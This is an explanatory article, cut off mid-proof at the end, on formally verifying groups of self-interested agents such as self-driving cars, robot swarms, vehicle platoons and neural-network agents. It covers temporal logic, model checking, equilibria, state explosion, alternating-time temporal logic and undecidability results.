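# Formal verification of groups of self-interested agents: what can and cannot be guaranteed

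## What a guarantee about a group of agents consists of

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system has a stated property. Unlike a test, which tries only some of the system's possible behaviours, a proof covers all of them. Chip designers use such proofs routinely, and engineers have applied them to a driverless airport shuttle and to collision-avoidance systems for aircraft. In projects like these, one organisation usually designs the whole system and can change whichever part makes a proof fail.

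A collective is a group of agents whose joint behaviour is at issue and that has no single decision-maker, such as cars of different makes on one street or the bidders in an online auction. The agents are often non-cooperative, meaning that each pursues its own goal and no agreement binds it to the others, though it need not be hostile. In *Game Theory Models for the Verification of the Collective Behaviour*, László Varga (2017) asked whether anyone can prove that self-driving cars will make traffic smoother, as people expect, when each car plans for itself. Varga argued that nobody can without cooperation, and that if the wanted behaviour cannot be verified, central control is the only option left.

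*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) lists three inputs to ordinary formal verification: a model of the system, a model of its environment, and the property to be verified. The verifier is a program that outputs yes or no, depending on whether the modeled system satisfies the property in the modeled environment. If the output is no, the verifier typically also supplies a counterexample, which is an execution that breaks the property.

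Each agent in a group is part of every other agent's environment, which blurs the line between system and environment. A slightly different division, into three parts, works better. The model consists of the rules for what each agent can do and what happens when they all act. The specification is the exact statement of the property. The third part is an assumption about how the agents choose among their available actions. A claim like "the cars will not block each other" is neither true nor false until all three are fixed.

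### The narrow road

This example adapts one of Varga's. Two cars, A and B, approach a narrow stretch of road from opposite ends. Parked cars leave room for only one to pass at a time. At each step, both cars choose simultaneously whether to go or wait. If both go, they meet in the middle and block the road permanently. If one goes and the other waits, the first passes, and the other can pass at any later step. If both wait, nothing changes.

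A state fully describes the situation at one moment, at the level of detail the modeller has chosen. The narrow road has five states: facing (neither car has moved), blocked, A through, B through, and both through. A joint action is one action for each agent, such as (go, wait), with A's action written first. The state and the joint action together determine the next state. A run is the endless sequence of states that results. In one run, the cars face each other for three steps, then A gets through, then B, and the state "both through" repeats for ever.

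Proofs about this model may not hold for real cars, which can reverse, while cars in the model cannot. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), in *无人驾驶名场面*, described a real meeting of this kind in Austin, Texas, where a Waymo, a Zoox and a Tesla Cybercab got stuck on a street lined with parked cars. The three companies' programs had no way to negotiate who should go first. According to the person who filmed it, the Waymo kept edging forward while the Cybercab repeatedly backed up and came forward again, without ending the standoff. A model with a "reverse" action would have more states and different answers, and it would need a property that rules out cars moving back and forth forever.

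The same caution applies to more serious models. *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* (Sogokon, Yuksek and colleagues, 2023) discusses a project that checked a drone's control system against a few of the British Rules of the Air, and notes that the result means little if the model does not match the aircraft. A mismatch is hard to avoid when a program has learned the model from data, so *Verification of Robust Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) looks for strategies that still work when the model's transition probabilities are somewhat wrong.

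### Searching every run

Specifications must describe behavior over time, so they are usually written in temporal logic, which Amir Pnueli introduced into computer science in the 1970s. Its two most useful operators are "always" (written G) and "eventually" (written F). On the narrow road, G ¬blocked means that the road never becomes blocked, and F both-through means that both cars eventually get through. Each formula defines a set of runs, and the system meets the specification if every run it can produce is in that set.

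Model checking automatically searches all possible runs of a model for one that breaks the specification. The narrow road has infinitely many runs, since the cars can wait for any number of steps, but it has only five states, and the program searches those. To check G ¬blocked, the program starts at "facing", computes where each of the four joint actions leads, and finds a one-step counterexample, since (go, go) leads to "blocked". To find a counterexample to F both-through in which the cars only wait, it looks for a loop that never reaches the goal. The joint action (wait, wait) creates such a loop because it leads from "facing" back to "facing".

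Sogokon and colleagues point out that formulas about single runs cannot express "it is always possible for the robot to reach D", because this concerns the branches open at each moment rather than the branch the robot takes. Logics that add the operators "on all paths" and "on some path" can express it. In the road example, both cars can still get through while they face each other, but this does not guarantee that they will.

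### Safety, liveness, stability, efficiency

A safety property requires that something bad never happens. In *Defining Liveness*, Alpern and Schneider (1985) specified that if a run violates a safety property, it does so at an identifiable point, after which no continuation can repair it. "Never blocked" is a safety property, and a run violates it at the step when both cars go.

A liveness property says that something good eventually happens. Under the same paper's definition, every finite beginning can be continued in some way that satisfies the property, so no finite observation can prove a violation. The definition covers every sequence of states that can be written down, including those that this road's rules don't permit. "Both cars eventually pass" is therefore a liveness property, even though under those rules the cars can never both pass once the road is blocked.

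Varga calls the situation in which both cars wait a deadlock. Alpern and Schneider count freedom from deadlock among the safety properties, and in their terms "deadlock" describes the blocked state better. Two waiting cars can still move at the next step, so waiting forever violates liveness. However, if both cars run a fixed program that tells each to wait until the other has passed, "facing" also becomes a state they cannot leave, which makes it a true deadlock.

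Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property of single runs is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. In practice people usually want both. A car can be safe by never moving, so a standard requirement for vehicles and robots is to reach the destination and hit nothing on the way.

Stability means that a system settles, staying in a given condition from some moment on. Temporal logic expresses this as "eventually always". By the 1985 definition it is a liveness property, but it is worth naming separately because a system can reach a good condition again and again without ever staying there, as when traffic swings back and forth between two routes. Stability does not guarantee a good outcome, though. On the narrow road, every run settles, because a car that has passed never comes back and a blocked road stays blocked, but some runs settle into a permanent jam.

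Efficiency means that the total cost is near the optimum, the lowest that any joint plan could reach. Suppose the cost is the number of steps each car needs to get through, added over both cars. In the best run, one car passes at step one and the other at step two, for a total of three. Each step on which both wait adds two. To judge whether a total of seven is bad, one has to know that another run totals three. Sogokon and colleagues make the same point with a robot looking for the shortest path across a grid. One execution is enough to check that the robot arrived, but checking that no shorter path existed requires comparing it with other executions. Properties that relate several executions are called hyperproperties. *Hyperproperties for Robotics* (2019) uses a logic built for them to state "shortest path", which ordinary temporal logic cannot express.

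One way around this is to compute the optimum first. "Total cost at most six" is then a requirement that a single run either meets or misses. The comparison becomes part of calculating the threshold, which can be the hard part when there are many agents.

### Strategies, payoffs and equilibrium

A strategy specifies what an agent does after every history it can observe. Car A's strategy could be "go at once", "wait until B is through, then go", or "wait three steps and go if B has not moved". If neither car's strategy involves randomness, the two strategies together determine exactly one run.

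The designer may know these strategies, because the programs are open to inspection. Another option is to assume nothing about them and demand a worst-case guarantee, a property that holds whatever the agents outside the designer's control do. A third is to assume that the agents pursue their goals rationally. With no assumptions, "never blocked" is false, as model checking showed. If A is known to wait until B is through, the property is true whatever B does, but nobody passes if B runs the same program.

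Seshia and colleagues doubt that the cautious choice of assuming nothing about other drivers is usable in city traffic, because a model that allows every possible behaviour will probably raise so many false alarms that the check is no longer useful. Bruyère, Raskin and Tamines (2022), in *Pareto-Rational Verification*, suggest describing what the other parties want instead of how they behave, and then checking only the behaviour that serves those wants. Their example is a self-driving car at a crossing, with two other cars and a set of traffic lights as its environment.

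Reasoning about what agents want requires payoffs. The simplest version of the narrow road is one-shot, meaning each car chooses once whether to go or wait. The first car to pass gets 2 and the second gets 1. If both go or both wait, each gets 0.

| | B goes | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| **A goes** | A 0, B 0 | A 2, B 1 |
| **A waits** | A 1, B 2 | A 0, B 0 |

A Nash equilibrium is a choice of strategies from which no single agent gains by changing its own. In the one-shot game a strategy is a single action, so there are four pairs of actions to check. At (go, wait), A's payoff would fall from 2 to 0 if it waited, and B's would fall from 1 to 0 if it went, so neither gains by changing. The same holds for (wait, go) with the roles swapped. At (go, go) either car would gain by waiting, and at (wait, wait) either would gain by going. Leaving random choices aside, the game therefore has two equilibria.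 The cars get past each other in both, but each car prefers the one in which it goes and the other waits.

"Never blocked" therefore holds in both equilibria but not in every run of the game. An equilibrium guarantee is a property that holds in every equilibrium, though perhaps not in other runs. Rational verification means checking whether a property holds in some or all equilibria of a system. *Rational Verification* (Wooldridge, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2016) sets out the approach and uses eBay to motivate it. Bidders wait until the last moments of an auction to bid, which is called sniping, and a model that lists every possible bid but leaves out the bidders' motives gives no reason to expect this.

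They go further and argue that a group of agents with different owners has no single specification, since each agent has its own standard of success. That seems too strong, because their own procedure takes a formula for the property of interest as an input separate from the agents' goals. A road authority that wants the street kept clear has a specification whatever the cars' goals are, and those goals belong in the assumption about the agents.

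### Three meanings of "cannot be guaranteed"

People say that a group's behaviour "cannot be guaranteed" or "cannot be verified" to mean different things. Often they mean that the property is false in some run, in which case verification has succeeded in showing that the property does not always hold. For example, without any assumption about the drivers, (go, go) is a counterexample to "never blocked". The remedy is to change the rules, weaken the specification, or find grounds for a stronger assumption about the agents.

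In other cases no algorithm decides the question in general. *Model-checking ATL under Imperfect Information and Perfect Recall Semantics is Undecidable* (Dima and Ţiplea, 2011) proves this for systems with finitely many states and three agents. The question is whether agents 1 and 2, choosing their strategies together, can keep the system in states marked "ok" forever, whatever agent 3 does. The difficulty comes from combining imperfect information, which means that an agent cannot tell some states apart, with unlimited memory. In the proof, agents 1 and 2 each observe a single yes-or-no signal and remember everything they have observed.

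For any computer program, in the idealised form of a Turing machine, Dima and Ţiplea build such a system in which the pair can succeed exactly when the program never halts. An agent must act the same way after two histories it cannot tell apart, and the construction uses this constraint to carry information from one cell of the simulated machine's memory to the next. No algorithm can decide for every program whether it halts, so none can decide for every such system whether the pair can succeed, which makes the problem undecidable. Many individual systems are still easy, including the narrow road, which anyone can settle by hand. The problem also becomes decidable for finite systems if each agent may react only to what it currently observes, because there are then only finitely many strategies and a program can in principle try them all.

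Even when a guarantee can be checked in principle, the check may take too much computation to carry out in practice. A system described by forty yes-or-no variables can have about a trillion states, although the description fits on a page. *The Complexity of Verifying Strategic Abilities in Succinct Systems* (He, Mittelmann and colleagues, 2026) analyses how this affects checking what a coalition, a set of agents that choose their strategies together, can bring about. If the agents see everything, the check takes time polynomial in the size of an input that lists every state, but in the worst case exponential in the size of the compact description that a practical tool reads.

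Accounting for equilibria also takes a lot of computation. *Rational Verification*, a later survey of the same title by Abate, Gutierrez and colleagues, reports that for standard models, checking whether a property holds in every equilibrium takes doubly exponential time in the worst case. To illustrate this growth, 2 to the power 2ⁿ is about four billion when n is 5 and has 309 digits when n is 10. A good tool may still handle a particular system quickly. But the size of the system multiplies with every agent added, and *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of agents built on language models, finds no general method for verifying an arbitrary group piece by piece. It does describe a smaller task, checking the agents' communication protocol for deadlocks, as tractable.

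If a check takes too much computation, a coarser model or a better algorithm may make it feasible. Faster hardware doesn't help when there is a counterexample, because the property being checked is false. Varga writes that nobody can verify the avoidance of unwanted behaviour. The paper's evidence is mostly counterexamples, in the form of road networks where some runs produce unwanted behaviour, though the wording might suggest that the problem is undecidable or takes too much computation.

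## Checking a group whose programs are known

A guarantee is easiest to obtain when every agent runs a program that the verifier can read. The programs determine what the agents do, so the verifier doesn't need to assume anything about what anyone wants. The guarantee holds however selfish the owners are, provided they disclose the programs and don't change them afterwards.

Suppose that on the narrow road, car A waits three steps and then goes, while car B waits until A is through and then goes. The verifier combines both programs and the road into one model, whose states record the situation on the road and whatever the programs need to remember. A's program counts to three. B's needs no memory, because B can see whether A has passed. That gives six states: the cars facing each other with A's count at 0, 1, 2 or 3, then "A through", then "both through". Each state leads only to the next,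 and the last repeats forever, so there is only one possible run. It never reaches "blocked", and both cars get through, although nobody commands either of them.

### State explosion

Larger groups are harder to check because the agents' numbers of local states multiply. A joint state contains one local state for each agent, so 10 agents with 10 local states each have up to 10¹⁰ joint states, and 20 such agents have up to 10²⁰. A computer that examines a billion states per second would need up to 10 seconds for the smaller group and up to about 3,000 years for the larger one. Researchers call this growth "state explosion."

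In *Towards Temporal Verification of Swarm Robotic Systems* (2012), Dixon, Winfield and colleagues ran into this problem with only three robots. They studied the alpha algorithm, a program for keeping a swarm of identical robots together using only short-range radio. Each robot drives forward and regularly checks how many others are in range. If the number falls below a threshold α, it turns round. Once it has regained contact, it turns left or right at random and drives on. Other researchers had already run the algorithm on real robots and in simulations, typically with 40 robots.

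The model puts the robots on a small square grid whose edges wrap around, so a robot that leaves at the top reappears at the bottom. On a 5 × 5 grid, a robot has 25 possible positions, four directions and two modes of movement, so it has 200 local states. Two robots have 40,000 joint states and three have 8 million. The largest model in the study, with three robots on an 8 × 8 grid, has 2.8 billion. By the same arithmetic, 20 robots on the 5 × 5 grid would have about 10⁴⁶ joint states.

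The team checked whether no robot loses the others for good, meaning that at any moment, there is a later moment at which at least α others are in range. The result depended on how the combined programs schedule the robots' moves. If the robots take turns, or if each may take any number of steps before another moves, the property fails for both two and three robots. In one counterexample, one robot drives west forever and the other south. If all robots move simultaneously, the property holds for two robots on every grid the team tried, but fails for three.

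Dixon and colleagues chose simultaneous movement after seeing these results. They argue that real robots move at nearly the same speed and check their radio contacts several times per movement step. The assumption of simultaneous movement is reasonable, but the two-robot proof now depends on it.

The evidence for the three-robot failure is stronger. One robot loses contact at the first step, turns round and follows the other two north at the same speed, so it never catches up. The other two don't react because they are still in range of each other. A longer radio range didn't fix the problem, nor did a threshold of two neighbours, and a separate simulation reproduced it. The weakness was already known, and an improved version of the algorithm addresses it.

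### Making the model smaller

An abstraction is a simpler model that leaves out detail but keeps every run of the original, and it may add others. On the narrow road, dropping A's counter would let A go or wait at any step. B still never goes before A is through, so "never blocked" holds in the simpler model and therefore in the original. "Both cars eventually pass" fails in the simpler model because A may now wait forever, which A never does in the original. So a proof for this kind of abstraction also holds for the original, but someone has to check a counterexample against the original.

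Another remedy is to split the proof, which avoids building the joint model. The verifier proves a property of each agent separately, using an assumption about the others, and then shows that the others meet that assumption. A's program guarantees that A goes at the fourth step whatever B does. B's program guarantees that B waits until A is through and then goes. Together these guarantees establish both properties, and each check involves only one program.

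The assumptions must not be circular, as they are in the deadlock where each car waits for the other to pass. A's program guarantees that A gets through if B does, and B's program guarantees the reverse. Both guarantees hold even if neither car ever gets through. A circular argument can still work for safety properties, because one can show that no agent can be the first to break its guarantee. This reasoning doesn't carry over to liveness properties, because there is no first moment at which they fail.

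*Formal Verification of Autonomous Vehicle Platooning* (Kamali, Dennis and colleagues, 2016) splits a proof by subject as well as by agent. In a platoon, a professional driver steers the front vehicle and the others follow automatically at short distances. Each follower has a program that decides when to join, when to leave and when to switch on automatic steering. The researchers wanted to check the program's actual code rather than a model of it. The only tool that could do this was too slow for a whole platoon and could not handle clock time. A second tool could handle clock time, but not the reasoning inside the program.

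The verification therefore had two parts. The first checked each vehicle's decision program alone, with all time limits removed from the model of its surroundings, so that "a reply arrives within three seconds" became "a reply arrives eventually". Removing the limits only adds possible runs, so any property that holds in every run without them also holds with them. The second part checked the timing of the whole group, with each program replaced by a simplified model of its inputs and outputs. A theorem combines the two results. It applies because no single requirement involves both a vehicle's beliefs and timing, as "within five seconds the vehicle believes that it may join" would.

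Verification proved, among other properties, that a vehicle never starts to change lane without the leader's agreement, and that the vehicle behind the chosen spot has opened a gap by the time the joining vehicle has this agreement. Joining takes 50 to 90 seconds if the individual manoeuvres take as long as the engineers estimated. The decision check took around 12 hours. The later journal version, Kamali (2017), reports about 20 minutes, but still 12 hours for some properties. The timing check for a leader and three followers took under three seconds.

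The check was that fast because the leader handles one request at a time, so few events can happen in different orders. The vehicles make their own decisions, but they need the leader's permission to join or leave, which limits what we can learn from the platoon about groups without a controller.

When the agents are identical and it doesn't matter which one is in which state, a verifier can also record only how many are in each state. Ten agents with ten local states then have 92,378 joint states instead of 10¹⁰, and 20 agents have about 10 million instead of 10²⁰. Counting helps most when many agents share a few states. For the three robots on the 5 × 5 grid, it would only reduce 8 million states to about 1.35 million, because each robot's position is part of its local state.

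*Formal Verification of Probabilistic Swarm Behaviours*, by Konur, Dixon and Fisher, uses counting to analyse swarms of 100 to 500 robots that search for food and carry it to a nest. The model ignores positions, has five states, such as "searching" and "resting", and replaces chance with averages. If 20 robots are searching and each finds food with probability 0.3, exactly six find food at that step in the model, though in a real swarm it might be three or nine. The model rounds any fraction to a whole robot. The paper proves that a swarm starting with 2 million units of energy never has less than 1.9 million, even as food gradually becomes scarcer. The proof covers only the averaged swarm, so an unlucky real one could do worse.

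### Groups of unknown size

A designer often doesn't know how many agents there will be. *SMT-based Safety Verification of Parameterised Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) gives the example of checking that two agents are never in a restricted area at once, however many agents there are. Checking groups of 2, 3, 4 and so on would never finish, so a proof for every size needs a different argument.

No algorithm can decide in every case whether a property holds for groups of every size. *A Counter Abstraction Technique for the Verification of Probabilistic Swarm Systems* (Lomuscio and Pirovano, 2019) cites a 1986 paper by Apt and Kozen for this result. One argument for it uses a line of identical agents, each storing one cell of a computer's memory. The agents carry out a computation by passing control to their neighbours, and if the computation needs more cells than there are agents, the group stops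 without a result. A group of some size therefore reaches the state "finished" exactly when the computation ends. An algorithm that could decide whether "no group of any size ever reaches this state" would also decide whether any given program halts, which no algorithm can do. The undecidability applies only to the claim about all sizes together, since each group is finite and a program could check it by itself.

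Some kinds of group have a cutoff, which is a number of agents large enough to show every behaviour relevant to the property. A proof for a group of that size also covers every larger group. *Automatic Verification of Parameterised Interleaved Multi-Agent Systems* (2013) reports that a tool checked a group of two robots in under 0.1 seconds, and the result covered any number of robots. Without the cutoff, the tool had not finished building a model of 90 robots after an hour.

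A cutoff exists when additional agents can't make anything new happen to the agents that the property mentions. In the restricted-area example, checking two robots is enough if they could do by themselves anything they do in a crowd. But if the area has a gate that opens only when three robots push it, two robots never get in, and a check of two would pass a design that fails with three. A real example is the alpha algorithm, which passes with two robots and fails with three when the robots move simultaneously. Researchers therefore have to prove that a number is a cutoff, and they have done so for groups that communicate in restricted ways.

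Lomuscio and Pirovano's method doesn't need a cutoff. Their abstract model individually tracks only the agents named in the property. For the others, it records only which local states contain at least one agent. When one of these other agents leaves a state, the model allows the state either to become empty or to remain occupied. This one finite model covers groups of every size, so a property that holds in it holds for all of them. But the model also contains runs that no finite group could produce, because a state in it can supply new agents forever, so a failure in the model doesn't show that the property fails for any real group.

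They tried this on foraging robots and asked how likely the swarm is to bring home two units of food within a given number of steps. The probability is at most 0.5 for six steps and at most 0.75 for eight, however many robots there are and however favourable the order in which they move. The check failed for a bound of 0.5 at eight steps, which leaves open whether that bound holds. The bounds are this low even for thousands of robots because at most one robot acts at each step in this model, so six steps allow at most six actions by the whole swarm.

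The model for this experiment had about 278,000 states and took 48 seconds to build. With somewhat longer search times and distances, the tool exceeded its 150-second time limit.

Reaching agreement is harder to check this way, because an endless supply of dissenters would prevent it. Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2016), in *Formal Verification of Opinion Formation in Swarms*, built an abstraction that records what share of the swarm is in each state. Their robots must choose between two sites, A and B, and A is twice as good. Each robot repeatedly polls 25 random others, adopts the majority opinion, and explores the site it now favours before polling again. The check took about five seconds and, according to the paper, proves that the swarm eventually agrees on site A permanently.

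The result holds for swarms of any size much larger than 25. As in the foraging model of Konur and colleagues, the number of robots holding each opinion follows the average, so the proof doesn't cover improbable sequences of polls. The claim about site A also needs a condition missing from its formula, because the definitions let the robots start with any opinions. If they all start out favouring B, no majority for A can ever arise, and the swarm stays with the worse site.

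### Agents controlled by neural networks

A trained neural network is also a known program, as long as it has stopped learning. A verifier can work with the millions of numbers inside it, even though a person can't tell much from them. Many networks consist of units that add up weighted inputs and output the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Each unit therefore follows one of two simple formulas, so a verifier can represent the whole network as a set of linear inequalities with one yes-or-no variable per unit.

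*LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti, 2025) applies this to several neural networks that act in the same environment. Each network has a memory and may see only part of the environment. The paper proves that an algorithm can determine whether the group satisfies any property with a fixed time limit, such as "no collision within 20 steps". Without a time limit, the problem is undecidable, even though every program is fully known.

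State explosion takes another form here, because the inequalities need a new copy of every variable for each time step. Two agents with 64 units each, followed for ten steps, give 1,280 yes-or-no variables. In the worst case, an exact solver has to try exponentially many combinations of them.

A method that needs less computation tracks only a lower and an upper bound for each quantity over time. In one of the paper's examples, a small network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, both between 0 and 1. One unit computes x₂ − x₁, or zero if that is negative, and another computes x₁ + x₂. At each step the network adds the first result to a running total and subtracts the second, and the total can't go below zero. The total stays at zero, because both results depend on the same inputs and the first is never larger than the second. The bounds don't capture this relationship. They allow the first result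 to be 1 while the second is 0, so the total might grow by 1 at every step. The method can therefore prove that the total is at most 2 after two steps, but not after three. Hosseini and colleagues use the bounds to settle as many yes-or-no variables as possible and leave the rest to the exact solver.

For properties without a time limit, they use methods that sometimes return "unknown". One is the loop search used on the narrow road. Another looks for an invariant, which is a set of states that contains every starting state and that no step can leave. If every state in the set is safe, the group is safe forever. On benchmark tasks with one or several agents, their tool was faster than earlier ones in every case, up to ten times faster, and it was the first to verify properties both with and without time limits.

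So far, the property has had to hold whatever the environment does. If the environment is random, one can instead ask how probable a violation is. *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses this question for networks with memory.

*Learning Safe Control for Multi-Robot Systems* (Garg, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compares the main ways of making groups of learning robots safe. Some methods train a safety certificate together with the controller, and others build safety constraints into the training. According to the survey, both offer guarantees in theory but not in practice, because the theory's assumptions tend not to hold, and only "shielding" offers guarantees in both. A shield is a separate filter that overrides unsafe actions, and it requires the designer to know how the robots move.

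Robots can also do part of the checking themselves while they operate, an approach that people now try with language-model agents too. *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification* (Phillips, Tran and Bradley, 2026) describes an outdoor test with eight drones, none of them in charge. Every half second, each drone computes a box that contains every position and speed it could reach in the next four seconds, and broadcasts the box by radio. If a drone receives a box that overlaps its own, it brakes at once. Otherwise, the pair is safe until the received box expires. In the test, the ground station ordered all the drones to the same point, and they stopped without colliding.

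The team logged 140 flights, including six with all eight drones. On average, each drone received only about 60% of the boxes it was due, and when a box is missing, the receiver has no information about the drone that sent it. By the team's formula, the on-board computers could process boxes from almost 4,000 drones, but the radios would fail with far fewer. Such trials are rare. The team surveyed 330 recent papers on robot swarms and multi-robot systems and found that 8% included an outdoor experiment and 1% included one with more than three aircraft flying.

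### How much a proof covers

Researchers could prove properties of the swarms, or find the exact run that breaks one, even though the swarms have no central controller. The lack of a controller therefore doesn't by itself prevent a proof, and Varga's argument needs a further premise, for instance that the programs are secret or may change. This is often true of cars, because competing carmakers keep their code secret, whereas one designer writes the program for a whole swarm. Every update to a car's software would also require a new proof.

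Even with all the programs at hand, a verified claim can cover less than it seems to. These are signs to look for:

- The formula is weaker than the sentence that describes it. "Every robot regains contact again and again" sounds as if the swarm stays together. But as Dixon and colleagues point out, a swarm of four could split into two pairs and satisfy the formula forever.
- The claim mentions any number of agents, with no cutoff or abstraction to back it up. Kamali writes that the timing check works for platoons of arbitrary length if one adds vehicles to the model. That is true of each length separately, and each needs its own check.
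- The surroundings in the model are too obliging. In an early version of the platoon model, every lane change succeeded. The program had no plan for a failed one, and the formal check couldn't reveal this. The team found out from a simulation.
- Someone has left out the hard part so that the check would finish. The platoon code that Kamali and colleagues verified lacks the procedures for coping with delayed messages, because with them the tool could not verify any property at all. The proof also assumes reliable communication, which the drones' radios did not provide.
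- The model works with averages. "The swarm will agree" then means that a typical swarm will.

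## Guaranteeing an outcome whatever the other agents do

Carmakers may keep their programs secret, and an update can change a program overnight. A designer who controls only some of the agents can still work out what those agents can enforce. On the narrow road, "never blocked" is not guaranteed if both cars can do anything, but car A can guarantee it by waiting. The operators "on all paths" and "on some path" cannot express A's ability to do this, because the claim concerns only the runs that remain possible once A has chosen a strategy.

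*Alternating-Time Temporal Logic* (Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman, 2002) introduced a logic for such claims, usually shortened to ATL. Its new operator is ⟨⟨C⟩⟩, where C is a coalition. The formula ⟨⟨C⟩⟩ G safe means that the members of C have strategies that together keep the system in safe states forever, whatever the other agents do. ⟨⟨C⟩⟩ F goal means that they can make the system reach a goal. The older operators, "on every run" and "on some run", are special cases. An empty coalition controls nothing, so it can force a property only if every run has it. A coalition of all agents controls everything, so it can force a property if some run has it.

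One of their examples is a protocol that lets the processors of the Gigamax computer share memory. No processor should ever be permanently locked out of a memory cell. The formula that engineers had checked required only that at every moment, some continuation gives the processor access, even if it needs the help of all the other processors. The ATL version requires the processor to be able to get access no matter what the others do.

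A component that can force a goal whatever its environment does can still force it inside any larger system. A verifier can therefore check the component alone and avoid the state explosion of the joint model.

### Computing what a coalition can force

For a safety property, the algorithm works by elimination:

1. Start with the set of all safe states.
2. For each state in the set, check whether the coalition has a joint action that keeps the next state in the set, whatever the other agents do at the same moment.
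3. Remove every state for which it has no such action.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until a round removes nothing.

The states that remain are exactly those from which the coalition can stay safe forever. In each of them, the coalition has an action that keeps the system among these states whatever the other agents do, and always choosing that action is a strategy that needs no memory. From a removed state, the other agents can respond to any coalition strategy in a way that eventually leads to an unsafe state.

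*Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games* (Brice, 2025) gives an example in which the algorithm removes a state. A hydroelectric dam plays against an opponent that controls the weather and the demand for power. The safe set starts with every state except "flood". In one of these states, the water is high and the dam is waiting for the next event. Rain can then cause a flood, so the first round removes this state. In the state just before it, the dam chooses whether to release water. That state stays in the set, because releasing water brings the level back to medium. The second round removes nothing, so the dam can prevent floods forever by releasing water whenever it has this choice.

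On the narrow road, suppose the coalition is A alone and the property is "never blocked". The set starts with the four states other than "blocked". In "facing", A can wait, and then the cars either still face each other or B gets through. No move from the other three states leads to "blocked". The first round therefore removes no states, so A alone can guarantee that the road is never blocked.

To check whether a coalition can reach a goal, the algorithm works in the opposite direction, starting with the goal states and repeatedly adding every state from which the coalition can force the next state into the set. If the goal is that A passes, the set starts with "A through" and "both through". The first round adds "B through", because A can then go without risk. It doesn't add "facing", because B may go if A goes and wait if A waits, so A cannot force its own passage from there. Together,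 the two cars can force "both through" from "facing". The first round adds "A through" and "B through", and the second adds "facing", because (go, wait) leads to "A through".

B alone can't stop A from passing either. If B's strategy is to wait, A can pass by going, and if B's strategy is to go, A can pass by waiting first. Because the cars choose simultaneously, sometimes neither side can force the outcome it wants.

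A can do better by choosing at random. Suppose A goes with probability 1% at each step while the cars face each other, and always goes once B is through. If B waits forever, A is certain to get through eventually, after 100 steps on average. If B goes at some step, there is a 1% chance that A goes at the same step and the road becomes blocked. So A passes with probability at least 99% whatever B does. If A goes with a smaller probability at each step, the guarantee is stronger but the wait is longer. No strategy guarantees 100%, because B could go at the first step where A might go. *Verification of Robust Multi-Agent Systems* uses a probabilistic version of ATL that can express claims of this kind.

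### How long the check takes

If the agents see the whole state, checking an ATL formula takes time proportional to the number of transitions in the model times the length of the formula. Each state has one transition for every joint action, so with 20 agents that have two actions each, a single state has about a million transitions.

When a system is given as the kind of compact description that practical tools read, every algorithm for checking whether agents can guarantee an outcome takes exponential time on some inputs, according to an older result by van der Hoek, Lomuscio and Wooldridge that He and colleagues cite. Claims about the next step alone are easier, because a program can check them with a polynomial amount of memory.

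In ATL, each coalition operator applies to a single "always", "eventually" or similar operator. A more general version, ATL*, allows any combination, such as "A keeps the road clear and eventually passes". Checking an ATL* formula takes doubly exponential time in the worst case, even when the model lists every state.

*Alternating-Time Temporal Logic with Mean-Payoff Guarantees* (Najib, 2026) studies coalitions that must achieve both a temporal goal and a minimum long-run average payoff. The two requirements must be checked together, because a coalition may be able to guarantee each one but not both. For example, an agent that chooses once between a road to its goal and a road with a high payoff can force either outcome, but no single strategy achieves both. Najib proves that the combined problem is still doubly exponential, like ATL* itself. The memory that a strategy needs can grow with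 the precision of the payoff target. For example, a robot that earns 1 per step of work and 0 per step at a charger, and that must keep returning to the charger, has to count to about a hundred to reach an average of 0.99.

### Agents that see only part of the system

All of this assumes that each agent knows the current state. Suppose car A cannot see B. After one step of waiting, A knows only that the state is "facing" or "B through". If A goes, it may meet B. A can still keep the road clear, but only by waiting forever, even after B has passed.

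A general method for a single agent with partial information is to track the set of states the agent considers possible and run the same elimination on these sets instead of on single states. A system with n states has fewer than 2ⁿ such sets, so the problem is decidable, but solving it may take exponential time.

When agents see only part of the system, how much they remember also matters. Two cars that see nothing can both get through if they have agreed that A goes at the first step and B at the second. B needs enough memory to know that one step has passed, because without it B would have to do the same thing at every step. Vester (2013), in *Alternating-time temporal logic with finite-memory strategies*, generalises this with a game that an agent wins only by waiting for exactly k rounds and then going. The agent needs at least k memory values to win. The table summarises Vester's comparison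 for ATL on models that list every state.

| What the agents can remember | Agents see everything | Agents see only part |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, or up to a fixed limit | Polynomial time | Decidable, but probably not in polynomial time |
| Any finite amount | Polynomial time | Undecidable for three or more agents |
| The whole history | Polynomial time | Undecidable for three or more agents |

If agents have no memory, or a fixed limit on it, a program can try every strategy. But when the system is described compactly, a single strategy may be exponentially large. For agents without memory, He and colleagues showed that the problem is then complete for a class called P^NEXP. Roughly, a program can solve it if given the answers to a polynomial number of questions of the form "is there an exponentially large table that passes this test?" It may need several answers because a formula can also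 state that some coalition has no strategy, and can nest such statements. An earlier paper had claimed that the problem belongs to the smaller class NEXP, for which one question is enough, but they found errors in both halves of its proof.

### Why two teammates can be harder than one controller

The undecidable cases in the table require at least two agents on the same side who observe different things. Dima and Ţiplea built their system so that two such agents have to simulate a Turing machine. The machine has an unlimited tape of cells and a head on one of them. A finite set of rules determines what the machine writes, which state it enters, and whether the head moves left or right.

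The system has only finitely many states, so no single state can hold the tape, and the construction spreads it over many runs. Each run represents one place on the tape, either a cell or a separator between two cells. The system's state at each point in the run shows what is in that place at that moment.

The system starts by alternating between "new cell" and "new separator", and agent 3 chooses the place by deciding at each one whether to stop or continue. Agent 1 observes only a signal at every new cell, and agent 2 observes only a signal at every new separator. Agent 1 has counted five signals whether agent 3 stops at the fifth cell or at the separator after it, so agent 1 cannot tell these two runs apart. Agent 2 cannot tell that separator from the sixth cell, because it has counted five signals at both.

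Now suppose that the head is on the fifth cell and the rules tell it to move right:

- In the run for the fifth cell, the system stays "ok" only if agent 1 names this move.
- Agent 1 can't tell that run from the run for the separator, so it has to name the move there too. The separator then records the move.
- At the next step, the separator stays "ok" only if agent 2 names the same move.
- Agent 2 can't tell the separator from the sixth cell, so it also names the move there. This puts the head on the sixth cell.

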